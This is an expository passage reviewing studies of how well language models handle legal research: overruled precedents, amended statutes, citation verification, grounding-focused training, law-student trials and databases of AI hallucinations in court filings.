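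Whole judgments are much harder for language models. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested models on 236 examples of a US Supreme Court majority explicitly overruling an earlier decision. They gave each model the full text of the overruling case (median length about 17,600 words). The three tasks were to name every case that the decision overruled, to confirm that it overruled a particular case, and to reject the impossible suggestion that the earlier case had overruled the later one.

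| Model | Named the overruled cases | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

Some wrong answers listed only some of the decisions a court had overruled. *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled both *Booth* and *Gathers*, but one model's answer included only *Gathers*. A citator built from that answer would still show *Booth* as good law. Other wrong answers gave a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule.

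Zhang, Savelka and Ashley conclude that the models rely on shallow logic, because they could reject an impossible order of dates but often failed to confirm a real overruling. The evidence for this is mixed. Confirming a named case should be easier than finding it, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro did far worse at confirming, mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. It may have been too cautious rather than unable to understand the text. The correct answer in the confirmation task was always "true", so the results don't measure how often a model would wrongly report that a valid case had been overruled. Qwen scored so low on the first two tasks that the test setup may have had a problem.

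GPT-5 did worse on older cases. It named the overruled cases in 82% of the examples from 1954 onwards, but in only 6 of the 17 (35%) from before 1882. The researchers attribute the difference to archaic language and mostly modern training data. Models may also remember famous modern overrulings from training, in which case the higher figure partly reflects memorization.

The test gave models an advantage that an ordinary search may not. If a search returns *Casey* but not *Dobbs*, the model can identify *Casey* as no longer good law only from its training or from a label in the database.

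### Tests with amended statutes

Prior and colleagues tested both ways of applying the wrong version of a statute. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 697 questions from German statutes, and legal experts accepted 312. For 115 of these, the right answer depends on an amendment made after the tested models' training data ended. In one, a tenant emails an objection to a landlord's notice in February 2025. Before 2025, the law required a signed letter, so a model relying on the old law would answer in the landlord's favor. The other 197 concern earlier events and require an older version of at least one provision.

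The researchers compared closed-book answers with retrieval from a database of dated versions. A program read the date of the events from the question and removed every version not in force on that date. The table shows how often answers earned full marks for their conclusion and for using the right version. The retrieval columns give results for embedding search, and the last three rows cover the questions about one older provision.

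| Law needed and model | Conclusion, closed-book | Conclusion, retrieval | Version, closed-book | Version, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law, GPT-5.1 | 40% | 83% | 14% | 75% |
| New law, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 87% | 5% | 70% |
| Older law, GPT-5.2 | 50% | 73% | 35% | 56% |
| Older law, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 79% | 15% | 73% |
| Older law, DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 50% | 12% | 48% |

Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model could reach the right conclusion from the wrong law. GPT-5.1 often did so. Its closed-book conclusions about the new law were right 40% of the time, but none of its answers earned full marks for reasoning. Even with retrieval, no model earned full marks for reasoning on much more than half the questions. General web search was less reliable than the dated database, especially for older events.

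The closed-book scores are probably somewhat too low. The prompt told models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if the information was insufficient, but this condition provided no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions about a single older provision. The retrieval systems also added both statutes and a date filter, so the main comparison cannot separate their effects. Prior and colleagues report that accuracy fell substantially when they removed the filter on a subset of questions, but give no figures.

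The Thai test isolates the effect of the law's version much better. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the provisions that the court relied on in 1,670 real cases, either as they stood on the date of the decision or as they stand today. Three language models marked the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's criteria.

| What happened to the law after the decision | Cases | Points lost with today's text |
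|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amendment that changed only the wording | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amendment that changed the relevant rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repeal | 424 | 0.79 |

The loss is largest after a repeal because today's law has no text to supply, so it reflects the harm of missing rather than misleading law. In both the amended and the repealed cases, most of the lost marks were for reasoning. Using today's law lowered agreement with the court's verdict by only 1.6 percentage points for the amended cases and 4.5 points for the repealed ones.

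These averages may understate the risk for better systems. Muse Glimmer, the strongest of the 13 models when given the provisions, lost 0.45 points across all the amended cases and 1.35 on the repealed ones, compared with averages of 0.25 and 0.79 for all 13 models. A model that uses sources well probably loses more points when the source is wrong. The leading commercial models were tested only with the correct historical text, so the effect of outdated text on them is unknown.

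Akarajaradwong and colleagues also argue that checking citations misses reliance on outdated law. This is right in principle, because an amended section usually keeps its number, so a correct citation can point to the wrong version. But their scores don't clearly support it. When an amendment changed the rule, the score for citing the right sections fell by 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the score for the whole answer fell by 0.45 on a scale of 0 to 10. Relative to their scales, the two drops are about the same size.

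### Dated versions and date filters

These results favour storing every version of a statute with its dates and letting a program choose between them. Models are unreliable at recalling versions from memory. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models which version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date, and the best result was 61%. Models did much better when the question named a version and asked whether it was in force on that date. Gemini 3 Flash got 93% of these questions right with extended reasoning and 64% without. Scores for naming the version were lower partly because some answers were incomplete. GPT-5.4 often left out the label that identifies the version.

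Past versions of statutes can be hard to obtain. Germany has no official machine-readable database of them, so Prior and colleagues used a privately run website. Using a language model to reconstruct them would be risky. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test in which models had to apply an amending law's instructions to produce a statute's new text. The models produced exactly the right text 50% of the time for single amendments and 21% of the time for chains of amendments.

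A date filter also needs the right date. The German questions state when the events happened, but a real client may leave this out or describe events that span several years. Some of the Thai rulings applied laws that the legislature had already repealed, presumably because the events were older, so a filter set to the date of the ruling could exclude the law that the court used. A version history also may not show that a court has struck down a provision, as Missouri's Supreme Court did with the camping law that Lexis+ AI described as valid.

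### How past exam answers age

An exam answer applies the law in force when it was written, and nobody updates it when the law changes. The first *NitiBench* included 3,729 questions on Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code, based on its 2024 text. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations in the answer key were to outdated text, including the section on the minimum age for marriage. Few benchmarks would reveal such changes. Of 53 legal benchmarks that Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined, 44 cite statutes in at least some of their answers, but only nine clearly identify the version of the statute, and none grades a model on the version.

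A major reform can make many answers outdated at once. For example, a reform of the contract law in Japan's Civil Code that took effect on 1 April 2020 abolished Japan's version of the posting rule, so an acceptance now takes effect when it arrives. A 2018 exam answer that found a contract as soon as someone posted an acceptance would have been right at the time but would be wrong for a similar offer made today.

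This problem may have affected the essay experiment in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, because its sample answers predate the reform and its test questions come from after it. The prompt included an instruction to apply the law in force on the date of the exam, but the civil law examples may have contained the old rules. The study didn't measure this effect. All three models scored slightly higher in civil law with the examples than without, so there is no sign of serious harm, but each average is based on only three essays.

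Some old answers are still needed because the old Code governs many earlier contracts. One question in the study's dataset, for example, concerns a sale of matsutake mushrooms in September 2017. It would be better to store each answer with its date and the provisions it relies on, and have a lawyer review it when one of those provisions changes, than to delete all the old ones. Software can detect a change, but the size of an edit doesn't reliably show how much it matters. In the Thai test, small edits that changed the rule lowered scores, while large edits that changed only the wording barely lowered them.

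The stored answer should also state when its rule stopped applying. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites research in which outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers and explicit statements of this kind helped the larger models. The 2018 answer about posted acceptances would need to say that its rule applies only to offers made before 1 April 2020.

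## Why retrieved sources are hard to verify

When a system has relied on outdated law or made some other mistake, the reader has to catch it. The fourth premise is that citations let a reader do this. A link to the source helps, but verifying a legal answer takes five separate checks:

1. The cited source exists.
2. Any quotation from it is exact.
3. The cited passage supports the claim.
4. The source is good law.
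5. The answer hasn't left out a better authority.

An answer can pass four of these checks and still be wrong. For example, an answer to a question about a farm in California might quote § 63 of the Restatement. The section exists, the quotation is exact, the passage covers options, and nobody has replaced it. But the answer leaves out the California Supreme Court's decision in the San Jose restaurant case, and a link to § 63 doesn't lead the reader to that decision.

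### What a program can check

| Check | What a program can do | What remains for a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Look up the citation in a database | Investigate citations with no match |
| Quotation | Compare the words with the original | See whether the court was stating its own view |
| Support | Flag likely mismatches, with errors | Read the passage in context |
| Good law | Run a citator | Decide whether a warning affects the point at issue |
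| Missing authority | Run more searches | Judge whether something better exists |

The Free Law Project, an American non-profit that runs the free case law database CourtListener, offers tools for some of this work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes its Citation Lookup, which finds a case from its citation. A related service for developers checks every citation in a document against more than 18 million citations in the database and flags those it can't find. The organisation is also building a free citator, which it is testing on examples prepared with more than 80 volunteer legal experts.

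Hicks says Citation Lookup doesn't show whether a case supports the point it is cited for, and recommends reading carefully to check. Language models can attempt this check, but they have been too lenient in some tests and too strict in others. Checking citations also won't reveal some mistakes. According to Hicks, the legal AI company Harvey found that even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points the client didn't need to give up.

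The fourth premise also assumes that the reader has the necessary tools. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that people who represent themselves in court lack commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. They can use Citation Lookup for free, but until the free citator is ready, they have no easy way to tell whether a case is still good law.

### How long the checks take

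In the GDPR test by Das and colleagues, BM25 with GPT-5 averaged about 18 claims per answer. As an illustration, take an answer of that length in which each claim cites a different source. Assume that a lawyer needs one minute to find each source, one to compare the quotation, five to read the passage in context and one to run the citator. Searching for missing authority takes another 30 minutes for the whole answer:

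18 × (1 + 1 + 5 + 1) + 30 = 174 minutes

If a program found the sources, compared the quotations and ran the citator, the lawyer would still need 18 × 5 + 30 = 120 minutes. Automation would save less than a third of the time because reading takes the longest. These times are guesses, and several claims may share a source, which would shorten the work.

Most of that reading would confirm that the answer was right. BM25 with GPT-5 produced only about one hallucinated claim for every three GDPR answers. At 174 minutes per answer, it would take a lawyer about eight and a half hours to find each hallucinated claim, and the lawyer could easily start to check less carefully.

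Checking only the claims that sound doubtful can miss errors. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that a large study of 2023 models found no correlation between how confident a model sounded and how accurate it was.

### L-MARS and the citations behind correct answers

Yuan and Wang (*L-MARS*, 2026) tested whether web search improves answers to bar exam questions and whether the cited pages support the answers. On 594 questions from the official exams in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o-mini scored 55.2% without search, 55.9% with one web search service and 54.4% with another. Compared with no search, the first service led to four more correct answers and the second to five fewer, differences that could easily be due to chance.

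The citation audit used a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, on 100 of the questions. The simplest retrieval setup searched the web once. In the full system, a model acting as a judge checked whether the search results contained a rule that addressed the legal issue. If not, it wrote a better query and the system searched again, up to three times in all. A third setup also checked the finished draft and tried to replace any citation whose page it couldn't reach.

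Gemini 2.5 Flash then split each answer into separate claims and compared each claim with its cited source:

| Result | Closed-book | One search | Repeated search | Link repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 74% | 71% | 76% | 69% |
| Claims the source supports | 0% | 10.9% | 23.7% | 23.4% |
| Claims it partly supports | 0% | 2.2% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Claims it doesn't support | 0% | 51.4% | 54.1% | 36.5% |
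| Claims with an unreachable source | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Claims with no citation | 98.9% | 34.3% | 13.2% | 36.6% |

Accuracy hardly differed between the setups, given the small sample, but the quality of the citations did. Yuan and Wang summarise it with two measures:

precision = supported claims / claims with a citation

recall = supported claims / all claims

Precision, the share of citations that fully support their claims, matters most to someone who clicks on a link. It was 17% with one search and 27% with repeated searches. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.13 to 0.25.

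The unsupported claims may still have been true. For bar questions, the model was instructed to combine the sources with its own legal knowledge, and it answered about three quarters of the questions correctly when given no sources. It probably often stated a rule it had learned in training and cited a page on a similar subject. Such a citation is misgrounded, and the reader has to find proper support for the rule.

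Link repair raised precision to 37%, but the share of supported claims stayed at about 23%. Precision improved because the system cited less, and more than a third of its claims had no citation. Replacing a dead link can't help if the search never found a page that supports the claim.

Yuan and Wang contrast the 1% to 2% of their sources that were unreachable with the hallucination rates that Magesh and colleagues found for commercial tools, but those rates cover much more than invented citations. The rate of unsupported claims in this audit is a closer but still imperfect comparison.

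### When a person repeats the audit

A human annotator also checked 65 of the claims without knowing Gemini's verdicts. Claude Opus 4.7 opened the cited pages and picked out passages that might be relevant, and the annotator made the decision. Yuan and Wang measured agreement between the annotator and Gemini with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether the source fully supported the claim, kappa was 0.46, below the minimum of 0.55 they had set in advance.

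Much of the disagreement between Gemini and the annotator was about whether a page could be opened. The annotator could not open fifteen pages that had been available to Gemini, but could open ten that Gemini had marked as unreachable. Checking that a web source exists is harder than looking up a court decision because a site may block some programs or change its pages between visits.

Agreement between Gemini and the human reviewer was only 0.52, even after the researchers excluded claims that either had marked as unreachable. On another set of claims, Gemini agreed more closely with Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.66. Both samples are small, but two models can evidently agree with each other more than one of them agrees with a person. The audit therefore gives stronger evidence that repeated searching improved the citations than it does for the exact number of good ones.

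### Questions about current law

Yuan and Wang also wrote 50 multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on legal developments from 2024 to 2026. One example in their paper asks about the status of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The closed-book model answered that the order was still in force, while L-MARS found the revocation on government websites.

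GPT-5.4-mini answered 84% of the questions correctly without searching, 90% after one search and 92% with repeated searches. The gain from no search to repeated searches is only four questions, so it is uncertain.

The citations were far better than on the bar exam, with F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.77 for the three setups that searched before writing an answer. This is probably because a tax authority's website may state this year's standard deduction in one sentence, while no website explains how a rule of evidence applies to the invented facts of an exam question. Support is therefore easiest to check for simple facts and hardest for the application of law to facts, where models also make many of their mistakes.

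GPT-5.4-mini with its built-in web search also got 90% of the answers right, but its F1 score for citations was only 0.22. When the researchers fetched the linked pages separately, most didn't support the claim. A user who checked only the answers would not have noticed this difference between the two methods.

### Training models to agree with their evidence

Developers can also train a model to stay closer to its sources. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, did this with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is:

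reward = format + correctness + 2 × grounding

The format score is 1 if the answer has the required structure, and the correctness score is 1 if the model chose the right option. For grounding, a separate model estimates how likely a source is to support the reasoning and how likely it is to contradict it. The grounding score is the difference between these two estimates, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If there are several sources, the score uses only the one that most strongly supports or contradicts the reasoning.

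Tamo and colleagues tested four small models on American bar questions. The table shows the results before and after training. The last column is what remains after subtracting the categories they report, and does not appear in their paper.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of correct answers with supported reasoning | Share of all answers that were wrong but had supported reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
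| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.7% → 50.4% | 32.0% → 55.9% | 15.3% → 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 60.7% | 32.8% → 67.6% | 6.8% → 22.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.9% → 48.7% | 41.1% → 54.4% | 18.8% → 21.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.7% → 60.7% | 36.6% → 62.0% | 17.1% → 23.1% |

Training made the correct answers much easier to verify but did little to improve accuracy. The confidence intervals for accuracy extend about nine points either way, so even the largest gain is uncertain.

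The last column shows a drawback of training that the paper doesn't discuss. The evidence supported the reasoning in about 16% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers before training and about 56% afterwards, so a reader who checks the reasoning against the source would catch fewer of the errors after training. An answer that wrongly applies § 63's general rule to the farmer's option would be hard to catch this way, since the section does contain the rule.

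These figures need some caution because the grounding model was designed for biomedical text and supplied both the training reward and the test scores. The paper also describes the untrained models as working without retrieval. If the trained models had sources in the prompt, some of the improvement would come from the sources rather than the training. Tamo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the sources are reliable, so a model could learn to follow an outdated statute faithfully.

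### Trials with law students

The best evidence on people who use a retrieval tool comes from a randomised trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025). According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 law students each completed six tasks, such as writing to a client and analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a vLex research tool that searches legal sources.

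LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that the two tools tested each raised the quality of work on four of the six tasks. Vincent AI also cut the time needed on five of the six by 14% to 37%. The improvements were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed.

The researchers found three hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI, four in work done without AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview. vLex claimed in its press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that its tool, Vincent AI, "hallucinates even less than human researchers", but a difference of one hallucination across roughly 250 assignments per condition can't support that. The published abstract makes a weaker claim, that Vincent AI "avoids introducing more hallucinations". The difference between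 Vincent AI and o1-preview is also uncertain. If 14 independent hallucinations were equally likely to come from either tool, a split at least as uneven as three to 11 would occur about 6% of the time.

The counts also don't measure how well the students checked their work. They cover only what students handed in, so a low count could mean that the tool made few errors or that the students caught them. Vincent AI also supplied ready-made prompts, so retrieval was not its only difference from o1-preview. The time savings reflect only the checking that students chose to do. A practising lawyer who ran all five checks on every claim might save much less time, or none.

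A later experiment by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, gives some indirect evidence about checking. It involved about 100 law students, who received five sources on an unfamiliar rule and so didn't have to search, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help summarise the rule, and their summaries were 50% to 70% better than the other group's. They also did better at applying the rule afterwards without AI.

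In the last task, both groups had 20 minutes to revise their memos with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse, so some students evidently accepted changes they should have rejected. The trial didn't test citation checking, but it suggests that people who write good memos can still miss bad AI suggestions when time is short. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI under tight deadlines or when tired.

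### What court cases can and cannot show

Outside such experiments, the main record of failed checking is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. It had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. Most entries involve invented citations, but some involve false quotations or misrepresented cases.

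The database can't show whether retrieval prevents these errors, because most entries don't identify the tool. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026. Of these, 466 (79%) listed the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Roughly 30 to 40 named a product made for lawyers, such as Westlaw's CoCounsel.

Even when a lawyer names a tool, the source of an error may remain unclear. ChatGPT can be used with or without web search, and a lawyer may use several tools for one brief. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the lawyer named the legal research companies Casetext and vLex among her sources, but the court didn't determine where the errors came from.

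The database also doesn't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. It depends on someone noticing the problem, and opponents don't always notice. *Is this Citation on Point?* cites a California appeal court that sanctioned a lawyer for AI-generated authorities but refused to award money to the other side because it hadn't alerted the court to them. A misgrounded citation to a real case is harder to notice, so the database probably misses more of those.

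The number of new cases in the database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. This is plausible for invented cases, which are easy to prevent and detect. But some recent cases may not have reached the database yet, and a shift from invented cases to misgrounded citations would also lower the count.

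### False sources that look real

Opening a source helps only if the source is genuine. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about the missing cases, the lawyers submitted what appeared to be copies of the opinions. Charlotin records that ChatGPT had generated those as well, and that they contained more false citations. Asking the same model for the full text of a case therefore does not verify that the case exists.

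A web search can fail in a similar way. Midwest Frontier AI found that Google's AI summaries sometimes described nonexistent cases as real when given only a made-up citation. They did so even when the search results included a court order criticising a lawyer for citing the same fake case.

In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited an invented precedent to the High Court in England. The newspaper understood that the reference had come from an AI response during an internet search. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report, which adds that two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

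Genuine court documents can also contain false citations. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that judges' own orders are among the documented cases of AI hallucination. An order that punishes a lawyer for citing invented cases may also name those cases, as the decision in *Mata* did. A program that only searched official sources for a case's name could find such an order and treat the invented case as real. A reliable check has to find the cited decision itself, under its own citation, in a database of court decisions.
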